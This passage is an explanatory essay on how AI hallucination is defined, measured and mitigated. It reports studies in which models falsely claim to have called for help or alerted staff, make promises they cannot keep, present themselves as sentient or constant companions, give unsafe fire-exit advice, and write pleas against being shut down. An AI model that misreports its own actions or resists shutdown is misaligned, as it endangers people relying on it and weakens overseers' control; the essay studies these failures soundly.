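# Can AI hallucination be filtered out, or must the model itself change?

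## What hallucination is, how it is counted, and where it can be stopped

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Such models run chatbots, search summaries, coding assistants and a growing number of tools in hospitals and law offices, and they write fluently whether or not the content is right. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources, but is presented as sound. Engineers can put a filter behind the model to check its text before anyone reads it, or they can change the model so that it makes fewer such statements. Several other remedies fall between these two.

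### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text y of T tokens is the product of these single steps:

P(y) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A program that can predict one token can write a page, one token at a time. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into three stages: pretraining, alignment (often called post-training) and inference.

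In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large body of web pages, books and code. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The weights come to store a lot of knowledge, but also incidental patterns in the text. A model asked for the capital of Canada may answer "Toronto" because that name appears near "Canada" far more often than "Ottawa" does.

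Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on example instructions paired with good responses. They then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model learns which responses people prefer, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make responses that the second model scores highly more likely. Much of a model's readiness to say "I don't know" comes from post-training.

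Inference is running the finished model on an input, with its weights fixed. The input passes through the model's layers, each of which computes intermediate numbers called activations, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by probability. Random draws are one reason the same question can get different answers. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

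The input usually contains more than the user's question. The company that deploys the model adds standing instructions, and its software may add documents. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens.

### Factual errors, unfaithful statements and abstentions

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term came to cover false claims about the world.

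"Hallucination" can mean either a factual error or an unfaithful statement. A factual error, such as the claim that Titan and Europa are the moons of Mars, conflicts with the world. An unfaithful statement conflicts with, or goes beyond, the documents in the model's input. Liu and colleagues give the example of a summary that says a company's revenue exceeded analysts' expectations, when the article being summarized says it missed them.

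A statement can be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" when asked where the 2024 Olympics took place according to a document that says Mars. It also gives the reverse example, in which a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host. That answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. They judge hallucination against a model's training data and input, and treat truth about the world as a separate problem, "factuality", with separate remedies. Abstention reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, whereas up-to-date documents do add knowledge. This division is sensible for someone building a model, but the outdated answer still misleads a reader who acts on it, so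 for questions of safety it belongs with the factual errors.

Which standard applies depends on the task. Suppose the input contains the sentence that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked for the address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering would not. Their formal definition makes the choice explicit. An evaluator fixes a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world), the part of W that the model can see, and a policy P for deciding which source wins when sources conflict. For an input x and an output y containing the set of claims C(y), a truth function T labels each claim c true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if

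there is a claim c in C(y) with T_{W,P}(x, c) = false.

The reply about Holmes is a hallucination if W is the passage, but not if W is the real world. If a model invents a population for a fictional country and no source gives one, Liu and colleagues label the claim "unknown" and do not count it as false, even though it goes beyond the documents and is therefore unfaithful in the sense above.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". It is neither a right answer nor a hallucination, and much of the confusion in published figures comes from how people count it.

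### When a hallucination becomes a safety failure

Most hallucinations hurt nobody. A hallucination becomes a safety failure when someone relies on it, the resulting harm is serious, and nothing in the text warns the reader. Chen and colleagues recount that the news outlet CNET used a generative system to write personal finance articles, and an internal review found factual errors in more than half of them. Readers could well have relied on those articles, though the known result was a round of corrections. The potential harm is greater in medicine. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) reports that the older model GPT-3 produced fluent but fabricated prescriptions when given incomplete clinical prompts. A lawyer who files an invented precedent has also relied on text that looked exactly like a real case.

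An unfaithful statement can do as much damage as a factual error. If a doctor prescribes half the usual dose of a drug and a summary of the patient's chart gives the usual dose, the summary will match the textbook, but the patient will get too much.

The missing warning is the condition that engineers can change most directly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) consider a confident wrong answer more dangerous than a doubtful one because it gives the reader no cue to check it. In Chen and colleagues' example, a hospital assistant must not suggest treatment that contradicts approved guidelines. It must also explain its uncertainty and pass the case to a person when a safety filter trips.

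### One model, three hallucination rates

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30, its wrong answers amount to 10% of all questions, 14.3% of the 70 it attempted, and 25% of the 40 it did not answer correctly. Researchers use "hallucination rate", or a similar name, for each of these figures.

Sources divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 hard factual questions, divides by the questions not answered correctly. Its formula is i / (p + i + a), where i counts incorrect answers, p partially correct ones and a abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a medical test, also divides by all questions not answered correctly, including refusals. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the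 same title as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, divides by all questions and calls the result an error rate.

The choice can reverse a comparison between models. The table shows the example alongside four real models. Two were tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and two on PreciseWikiQA, the part of *HalluLens* that draws short questions from Wikipedia. The remaining columns are calculated from the published figures.

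| Model and source | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14.3% | 25% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Bang and colleagues) | 8.7 | 8.2 | 83.1 | 8% | 48% | 9% |
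| GPT-4o (Bang and colleagues) | 52.6 | 43.3 | 4.1 | 43% | 45% | 91% |

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o have about the same error rate on the questions they attempt, but the small Llama model declined 83% of questions and GPT-4o declined almost none. As a result, among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, the share that got a wrong answer instead of a refusal is ten times higher for GPT-4o.

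Someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have needs to know what share of attempted answers are wrong. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show what a model does when it has no right answer to give, but not how often that happens. This second rate is easy to misread. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the AA-Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then credits one model with 54% accuracy and an 88% rate. Those cannot be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions the model did not get right, so it answered about 40 questions in 100 wrongly.

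Claims of improvement are ambiguous in the same way, and Liu and colleagues ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced. Suppose a filter behind the model in the worked example blocks four of its ten wrong answers and ten of its 60 right ones. Six wrong answers and 50 right ones remain. The hallucination rate falls by 40% as a share of all questions, by 25% as a share of attempted answers and by 52% as a share of questions not answered correctly. The last figure is the largest partly because the ten right answers that the filter blocked now count as questions not answered correctly, which increases the denominator. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the number of correct answers is reported with it.

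The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or responses. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 12.7% of the individual claims made by the model o3 were incorrect, but 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The second rate is the relevant one for a person who acts on a whole response.

A test's design can also make correct answers count as errors. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions on which the model receives no evidence and should always abstain, so even a true answer counts as a hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a grader that compares strings will mark a valid answer wrong if the reference list omits that wording.

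### What researchers have counted as hallucination

Papers differ in what they count as a hallucination, as well as in the denominator they use. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 35% of them, the word meant a confident or plausible error. In another 40% it meant any factual error, even one the model expressed with doubt. In 21% it meant output unfaithful to a document, and in 4% output that contradicts itself. These shares depend on how Kim and colleagues interpreted each paper. For example, they placed *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, under "any factual error", although it argues at length against that definition. But the papers would still disagree under any plausible reclassification.

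Researchers' own views differ less than their papers do. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. When a hallucination test doesn't separate the two, a method that flags answers beginning "I'm not sure, but" can score well while missing confident errors.

Kim and colleagues propose to sort errors by rephrasing the question, varying the instructions and changing the decoding settings, without adding any information. If any variant produces the right answer, the knowledge was in the model, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. If every variant produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. On two fairly small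 models, 62% of the questions first answered wrongly were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at some point. A failure to find the right wording looks the same as missing knowledge, so 36% is an upper limit for confabulations. The distinction affects the choice of remedy because better prompting cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

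### Five places to intervene

A false statement passes through five stages before it reaches a reader, and engineers can act at each one. The question about Kalai's birthday can illustrate them all.

1. The weights. Further training can teach the model the date, or teach it to abstain when it has none. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and changes of architecture are all model-side changes.
2. The activations. While the model runs, software can read its internal numbers for signs that it holds no such date, or alter those numbers to steer the answer. The weights stay as they are.
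3. The input documents. Software can look up a biography and place it in the input before the model answers, a technique known as retrieval.
4. The deployment instructions. The operator can tell the model to answer only from the documents, or only when it is sure.
5. The output. A program, a second model or a person can compare the finished answer with a record and pass, block or rewrite it. Such a check is an output-side guardrail.

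The choice between a guardrail and a model change covers only the first and last of these. Surveys can leave a similar gap. Lamba and colleagues define mitigation as work on text the model has already generated, and prevention as a change to upstream data or training. Retrieved documents and prompt instructions fit neither definition well.

That sentence is the easiest of the five remedies to apply, but its results are mixed. DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays despite having such an instruction. In the tests of *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, instructions alone brought the hallucination rate of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to zero, but the models also declined to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still hallucinated on 6%, and adding a gate on its output reduced that only to 4%. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to their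 variants inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, with nearly all of the difference reclassified as voiced doubt. A single doubtful reply among many variants was enough to reclassify a question, so an operator should not expect a drop of that size in daily use.

Access also limits the choice. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can usually control the documents, the instructions and the checks on output, while the developer keeps the weights and activations. Chen and colleagues describe a deployed system as a chain of modules, each passing its output to the next, and compare its defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through only if the holes line up. Adding defences helps to the extent that they miss different errors. For example, a false statement made without hesitation gets past both an instruction to admit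 doubt and a filter that looks for admitted doubt.

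## When a model is wrong about safety itself

Some hallucinations concern danger, rescue or the model's own abilities. If an assistant falsely tells a frightened person that security is on the way, that person may stop looking for help. Whether the claim is true depends on whether the software around the model contacted a security desk. An encyclopedia or patient record wouldn't contain that information, and an output-side guardrail that reads only the text can't check it.

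### Claims to have called for help

In July 2026 the independent researcher Eunna Lee named this error Protective Capacity Hallucination. A model in a protective role says it has taken, or is taking, a real-world action it cannot perform, such as contacting the police or treating a wound. Lee gave eight models roles such as water park assistant and told them nothing about the limits of their powers. None of them could summon staff, file a report or dispatch anyone. Lee then gave the models scripted conflicts set in a water park, a bar, a restaurant, a park, a library and an aircraft cabin, as well as conflicts between intimate partners.

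Lee also varied the format. In one version, a single speaker describes the incident to the assistant, as chatbot users do today. In the other, the assistant follows a live exchange between several parties and must answer in a prescribed format. The study ran each model 100 times in each of 17 conditions, for a total of 13,600 sessions. The table gives the share of all sessions in which a model claimed a protective power it lacked. The two service columns average six scenarios (two of them in the water park), and the last column averages two versions of the partner conflict.

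| Model | One speaker, service settings | Several parties, service settings | Several parties, intimate partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemini | 18% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT | 16% | 44% | 0% |
| Grok | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| Llama | 71% | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen | 34% | 48% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 48% | 98% | 28.5% |
| Mistral | 4% | 80.5% | 5.5% |

Every model made more false claims when several parties were talking. In the water-park scenario about unwanted physical contact, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false claims rose from 0% to 100%. Worse injuries did not have the same effect. No model exceeded 40% in any version of the partner conflicts, which involved weapons and bleeding wounds, while some service scenarios with no injury reached 100%.

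The single-speaker format is not safe either. In a water-park quarrel over seats, the four commercial models (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) made false claims in 57% to 100% of single-speaker sessions. Claude's 10% average in the first column is 60 of 600 sessions, and at least 57 of those 60 came from this quarrel.

Replies without a false claim usually included sympathy, something the user could do at once (such as rinsing the wound), an instruction to call emergency services or tell staff, and some legal or procedural information. Replies with a false claim typically lacked the instruction to call. In the conditions where nearly every session contained a false claim, referrals to real help fell to zero or close to it. So the users most likely to believe that the assistant had called someone were also the least likely to be told to call themselves.

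Lee's count includes even the offer "do you want me to call the staff?", because it implies that the model can contact the staff, which it cannot. Someone who accepts may lose time, but the offer is not yet a false claim that help is coming. The rates are therefore an upper limit on how often a model made that claim.

These conflicts are fictional, and there is less evidence from real use. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represent people who say chatbots harmed them, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. One concerns Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had repeatedly assured that his supposed mathematical discovery was real. According to Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o*, Brooks told the chatbot to report its own behaviour to OpenAI's safety team. It answered that it had alerted employees,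 which his lawyers say it had no means of doing. Another suit alleges that, shortly before Zane Shamblin's death, the chatbot wrote that it was "going to let a human take over". These are one side's allegations, but they show that a user could not tell from the wording of either reply whether a human was involved.

### Why partner violence drew fewer false claims

Lee's explanation is that developers train models to meet every kind of distress with help and reassurance, but teach them what to do when they cannot act themselves only for certain well-known risks. The model therefore has a ready answer for partner violence, such as referring the person to a crisis service. In a fight over seats, it has no such answer, and the pressure to help leads it to claim powers that a real protector would have. If this is right, more training in helpfulness would make the problem worse unless developers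 also taught models what to do in a wider range of situations where they cannot act. Lee did not test that prediction.

The two water-park scenarios are the best evidence for the account, because the role and the missing powers are the same in both. With a single speaker, the commercial models rarely made false claims about the unwanted contact but often made them about the seats. The role alone cannot explain that difference. Lee suggests that unwanted contact resembles harassment, for which models have rehearsed answers.

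But the contact scenario is also a problem for the account. If Claude had a rehearsed answer, it disappeared completely when several people were talking, while the rate for the partner conflicts stayed low after the same change of format. Training coverage would have to come in degrees, and Lee can measure those degrees only through the models' behaviour. Without access to the training data, the low rate is both the evidence for the coverage and the result that the coverage is meant to explain.

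Other differences could contribute. Lee acknowledges that the scenarios differ in severity, blame, the location of the injury and how the parties accuse each other all at once, so the design cannot isolate any one factor. A quarrel between partners also involves no facility staff for an assistant to summon, which may prevent some false claims without any special training, although the assistant could still invoke the police.

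The statistics establish the direction of the effects and little else. All eight models moved the same way in both comparisons. If each model were equally likely to move either way, the chance of such agreement would be

2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078,

which is the p-value Lee reports and the smallest that this test can give with eight models. Each condition also used a single wording. When a model makes a false claim in 100 sessions out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from 96.3% to 100%, but that interval describes repeated answers to one text and not what a paraphrase would produce. The effect of format is more secure than any single cell because it recurs across six different scenarios. Even so, the live exchange changed several things at once: the number of speakers, whom they were addressing and the instructions for the reply.

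### Telling the model what it cannot do

Lee recommends that whoever deploys a model state the limits of what it can do, and treats the partner scenarios as proof that specifying the right response is enough. But Lee also says that this specification came from training and is stored in the model's weights. None of the 17 conditions added a statement of limits to the model's instructions, so the study did not test the proposed remedy. Lee does not expect the remedy to work for Grok in the aircraft scenario, where it described giving care itself, for instance by applying a cold compress. Lee takes this to be deliberate role-play, and a company that wants role-play has no reason to forbid it.

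Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, did test a statement of limits, though on calmer requests. They studied promises that the software has no way to keep, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a program that will not run again until the user writes. They gave four fairly small models with publicly available weights 293 requests for things like reminders, news when a job finished, or a call from a colleague. When the models had no tools and no information about their own situation, they promised the impossible or reported something as done when it was not in 45.9% of all responses.

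The simplest remedy was a short paragraph telling the model that it runs only when the user writes, forgets past conversations and cannot contact anyone. This nearly halved the failures. It made no difference when the model had a scheduling tool, because a common failure then was to promise a reminder and never set it. A stricter instruction, which also told the model to use the right tool or say no, removed most failures but led to the most refusals of requests that the model could have met.

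A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses without any such help, mostly because it declined or asked a question. Tang and colleagues report its figures separately because it also graded all the responses, including its own. A low failure rate on reminders is also weak evidence about emergencies, since Lee's commercial models made few false claims in most single-speaker scenarios but many once the format changed. The evidence for Lee's remedy, a plain statement of limits, is therefore encouraging but indirect. It probably helps but probably leaves a good share of the errors in place, and neither study tested it on a person in danger.

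The third remedy, a four-step output check, removed more failures than the strict instruction and caused fewer needless refusals.

1. A model reads the reply and lists every promise of later action, without knowing what the assistant can do.
2. Ordinary code compares each promise with the assistant's tools and with facts about when the program runs.
3. A second prompt, which includes the list of tools, asks whether the reply reports a completed action that no tool call performed.
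4. If either test fails, a model rewrites the reply.

The check was compared with 400 human labels and reached a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It produced more false alarms than misses.

The same information would catch most of Lee's cases. If the assistant has no tools, the check is simple, because any claim to have contacted someone is false. It is harder when the assistant can raise a real alarm. The check by Tang and colleagues tests only whether the assistant called the right kind of tool, not whether the contents of the call match the promise, so a request that sent security to the wrong building would pass. A check for emergencies would need the address in the call and some confirmation from the people who received it. Wrongly flagging a claim is also more harmful here, since it could replace a true statement that help is coming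 with a denial.

Deleting the false claim is not enough, because the reply may still lack an instruction to call for help. The coding scheme in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) offers a useful standard for the rewritten reply. It records whether a chatbot admits that it cannot call emergency services and, separately, whether it links that admission to a reason for getting help from someone else. A rewritten reply should do both.

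A model can fail to protect a user without saying anything false, and a check for false statements would miss that failure. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the same account of a quarrel that ended with a fall down the stairs and a bump on the head. British clinical guidance calls for medical advice in such a case. Each model told the user to seek care in all 30 replies when the user typed into the text app, and did the same when researchers sent a recording or its analysis directly through the programming interface. In the voice app, the count fell to 25 for Claude, 25 for Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. Shorter replies account for only part of the drop, because GPT's spoken and typed answers were about the same length.

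The apps and the programming interface used different versions of the models, and the test had only one scenario, so the cause is still unclear. A deployer's test through one channel may not predict what people hear through another. Through the programming interface, no model ever asked whether the user was safe, while Gemini asked in 28 of 30 replies in the typed app. A check for omissions needs a list of what the reply must contain in a given emergency, as well as a test of what it claims.

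### Simulated feelings

A model can also mislead people about what it feels. *Being Kind Isn't Always Being Safe* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "affective hallucination" for language that simulates emotional presence and leads users to perceive a real relationship. The paper distinguishes three forms. In emotional enmeshment, the model claims to share the user's state ("I know exactly how you feel"). In the illusion of presence, it claims to be a companion ("I'm here for you always"). In fostering overdependence, it presents itself as a main source of support and invites the user to keep coming back.

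Some of these sentences are false in the ordinary sense. For example, a program that runs only when someone writes to it is not always there. Others are false only if the model feels nothing, which Kim and colleagues assume. They accept that their three categories have no objective ground truth, and they grade the wording of a reply without measuring its effect on the reader.

Their test, AHaBench, has 500 prompts adapted from posts in five mental-health forums on Reddit. They rewrote the posts as messages to a single listener and made some sound more dependent, for instance by adding that the writer has no one else to lean on. GPT-4o then scored each model's reply from 0 to 6 against a reference reply that the researchers had written with a psychiatrist's guidance. A score of 2 or lower counts as an affective hallucination.

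A companion dataset, AHaPairs, has 5,000 more prompts for training. Five models answered them, and GPT-4o rated the answers for neutrality, harmlessness and helpfulness, giving neutrality the most weight. The researchers used pairs of these answers for preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the better-rated answer in each pair. The table shows affective hallucinations as a share of all replies on AHaBench.

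| Remedy | LLaMA3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 74% | 8% |
| Examples in the prompt | 20% | 41% | 9% |
| Training on example replies | 14% | 30% | 19% |
| Preference training | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Preference training was the only remedy that worked on all three models, but training on example replies more than doubled Qwen's rate. Scores on general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and science changed by less than two percentage points. Larger size gave no protection, as the untrained 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a rate of 24%, three times that of the 7-billion version.

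GPT-4o helped edit the prompts, rated the training pairs and graded the test, which could have made the result circular. But two psychiatrists who had no part in building the test scored a sample of LLaMA's replies and found nearly the same fall, from 46% to 2%, and two other judge models agreed. The change in wording is therefore real. The study did not ask users, so it doesn't show whether the change helps anyone, and the trained replies could strike a lonely person as cold.

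It also covered only single replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and did so much more often in longer conversations. Because the study included only people who reported harm, the figure doesn't show how common such claims are in ordinary use. Claims of sentience may prolong conversations, or long conversations may weaken the safeguards.

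An output check for this error needs a rule for what an assistant may say about itself and enough of the conversation to apply it, but no record of tool calls. For example, Kim and colleagues allow "You are not alone" only where the reply uses it to encourage contact with people offline, so a list of banned phrases would not work. A second model could apply the rule with some success. GPT-4o agreed with the psychiatrists on whether a reply broke the rule in 86% of cases before training. But GPT-4o had a reference reply for every prompt, and none would exist for a message a user has just sent.

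Agreement on real conversations is lower. Moore and colleagues had a model label each message after reading it along with the three before it. Across all categories, the model's agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.566, only slightly below the human annotators' agreement with one another, which was 0.613. The people who define a check's rule disagree about a fair number of messages, so the check can hardly be stricter than they are.

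### Directions in a simulated fire

*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested models' advice about a danger outside the conversation, a fire in a building. The prompt offered four directions, and each model answered it 100 times. In the easy version, all five models chose the exit every time. The hard version added that the user's important thesis materials were in the lab.

That detail changed some models' advice. Gemini-2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 runs. In 32 it sent the user to the professor's office to fetch documents, and in one it chose a server room. The small model Llama-3-8b chose the exit in only 46 runs. GPT-4o did so in 98, and GPT-5 and the older Gemini-2.0 Flash did so in all 100.

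In a separate test, Han and colleagues asked the models to follow a long series of turns and name the final heading. Gemini-2.5 Flash was right every time, and Gemini-2.0 Flash was right in 42% of runs. The newer model was better at working out directions but worse at choosing a safe one, at least on this prompt. As in Lee's study, 100 runs of one wording cannot show how the models would respond to another. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and choosing among four options is simpler than guiding a person through smoke.

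Only the server room answer is clearly a hallucination in the sense of an unfaithful statement, because the scenario never mentions a server room. The room appears only among the answer choices. The 32 answers that pointed to the office followed a detail in the prompt but gave it the wrong priority. A check that compares the answer with the input would therefore stop only one of the 33 dangerous answers.

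To stop the rest, the check needs a rule that people must leave a burning building before they fetch anything, and it needs the direction that leads out. An engineer can write the rule in advance. In Han and colleagues' test, the prompt supplies the direction. In a real building, the direction would have to come from a floor plan and from sensors that show where the fire is now, because the exit on the plan may be behind the flames.

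## The argument that hallucination follows from what a language model is

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that on every subject a language model only relates words to other words, and cannot check them against facts outside the text, such as whether security is on its way or a corridor is on fire. They conclude that hallucination is a permanent feature of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. They published this thesis, the ontological claim, in September 2025 and developed it that December in *Incentives or Ontology* (2025), a reply to OpenAI's view that models guess because tests reward guessing.

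Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tokens refer only to tokens. A model learns which words occur together and never meets the things they stand for.
2. The model must always continue. At every step it computes a next token, and nothing in its design lets it hold back.
3. Nothing inside the model marks the absence of a fact. A missing fact and an unusual phrase both produce the same weak statistical signal.
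4. So where data are sparse, the model invents. It fills the gap with whatever best fits the surrounding text.

A model that can neither decline to answer nor detect that it lacks a fact will make things up. The dispute is about whether language models have these two limitations.

### Flat space and its boundaries

Ackermann and Emanuilov take their account of human understanding from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. On this view, a person first meets a hammer as something to build with, not as a handle with a head attached. The hammer belongs to a web of tools, tasks and purposes, which is shaped by time, mood and concern. A transformer also builds a web of relations, because its attention mechanism updates each token's activations with information from other tokens. But Ackermann and Emanuilov call the model's "semantic space" flat, because only statistical association shapes it. In a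 curved space, the order of events or the uses of objects would rule out some continuations in advance.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a prompt stating that Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo about celestial motion, and asking how this influenced his philosophy. Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. A model may still explain how Galileo's telescope changed Aristotle's cosmology, since both names often appear near words about astronomy and philosophy. The same model often gives the right dates when someone asks directly when each man lived. In their account, the direct question leads the model to a region where dates matter, and the broad question does not.

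They concede that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake, and they credit reinforcement learning and retrieval, which they call scaffolds that filter out obvious errors and leave the flat space underneath unchanged. That is a fair description of retrieval, but reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. If it stops a model from telling the Galileo story, the correction is in the same weights that produce everything else the model writes, so it is hard to see what has stayed flat underneath.

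An ontological boundary is where this kind of space fails, but the two papers locate it differently. In the September paper, a model reaches the boundary when a good answer depends on time, mood or some other structure that the model lacks. In the December paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov describe boundaries as regions where the training data are sparse or incoherent. A prompt about an obscure scholar leads to such a region, and the model combines nearby patterns into a plausible biography or citation. The Galileo prompt reaches a boundary in the September sense but hardly in the December sense, because plenty of text discusses both men.

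### Pleas against shutdown

Ackermann and Emanuilov also apply the claim to what models write about their own survival. They gave twelve models, including members of the GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Mixtral families, a statement about being shut down. The default prompt was neutral. An extended prompt added a fictional history of reasoning before the statement. A constrained prompt began with a reminder that the model has no self, goals or continuity. Each model answered each prompt ten times, giving 360 replies. A program scored the replies for first-person justifications, emotional appeals, attempts to negotiate and open protest.

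The extended prompt increased self-preservation language in ten of the twelve models. The largest increases on the study's intensity scale were 0.60 for Qwen3-32b and 0.50 for GPT-OSS-120b. The reminder reduced this language in most models.

Ackermann and Emanuilov read these pleas as hallucinations. They argue that the longer story makes talk of survival the most fitting continuation, and that the model recombines what people have written about fear and death. This extends the ontological claim to statements that bear directly on safety. Ackermann and Emanuilov see the danger in the pleas' fluency, not in any actual wish, because a reader could take a fluent plea as proof that the system wants to live.

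The same calculation as for Lee's eight models gives a probability of 0.039 here, so the direction of the effect is probably not due to chance. The experiment also shows that the same model, given the same shutdown statement, writes very different things depending on what comes before that statement, so one dramatic reply is weak evidence of a stable drive.

The study can't show why the language increased. The extended prompt differed from the default in content as well as length, and separating their effects would require an equally long history about something else. The model could be writing more pleas because it is playing along with the story, or because the story brings out a slight learned tendency to avoid shutdown. The reminder doesn't separate these explanations, because a model that follows instructions would tone down its reply in both cases. The study also measured only words,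 so it doesn't show what any of these models would do if it could act.

Many of the replies may not be hallucinations. "Please don't turn me off" is a request, so it is neither true nor false. "I have goals I want to finish" is false only if the model has no goals, which Ackermann and Emanuilov assumed and could not check. They list the small sample and the automated scoring as limitations and call the study illustrative.

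Their reading of the reminder is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. They say it adds curvature from outside and so prunes the pleas. But if one paragraph in the prompt can do that, the flatness of the space depends on the prompt as well as the architecture.

### "I don't know" is also a continuation

A transformer always computes a next token, but the available tokens include the ones that spell "I don't know" and a marker that ends the reply. The need to produce tokens therefore does not force a model to produce false ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept in the December paper that a model can learn to abstain. They call abstention a linguistic pattern that appears when the context resembles earlier contexts in which it appeared. Abstention prevents false answers only if that pattern appears at the right moments.

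OpenAI's SimpleQA figures suggest that a language model often has some basis for choosing which questions to decline. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on about half the questions and the older o4-mini on almost none, yet they answered nearly the same share correctly. If o4-mini had declined that many questions at random, it would have lost about half of its correct answers. These are different models, so abstention may not explain the whole difference in their results. Still, the newer model seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, which would be very unlikely if it had no basis for choosing.

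Ackermann and Emanuilov can reply that the basis is superficial. Perhaps the model has learned that questions with unfamiliar names tend to get "I don't know", and it will invent an answer whenever that cue is missing. This is plausible and could explain many of the newer model's wrong answers. But it would show only that the signal sometimes fails, not that there is no signal, and experiments can measure how often it fails.

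The December paper itself describes a possible sign of ignorance, the "weak continuation signal" that a model detects at a boundary. The paper argues that this signal cannot serve as a mark of ignorance, since true but rarely mentioned facts also produce weak signals. That makes it an imperfect mark, but training could still teach a model to abstain more often when the signal is weak, though the model would then withhold some correct answers. Researchers have also looked for better signals in models' activations, with results that are still in dispute.

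### What training on text leaves inside a model

The September and December papers both infer what a model can contain from how it learns. Ackermann and Emanuilov reason that, because pretraining rewards predicting text, the model encodes no objects or facts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. The inference leaves out the later training that gives models other goals, such as accuracy, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A model might predict text well partly because its activations track the things the text describes.

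Chronology makes a good test, since Ackermann and Emanuilov say that flat space doesn't structurally encode it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, had already looked for it in the Llama-2 models. They used base models, which have been through pretraining only, so neither retrieval nor reinforcement learning could have supplied the dates. Their data included the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They ran each name through the model, recorded its activations a, and fitted a linear probe, which predicts the year of death as a weighted sum:

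predicted year = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_n a_n

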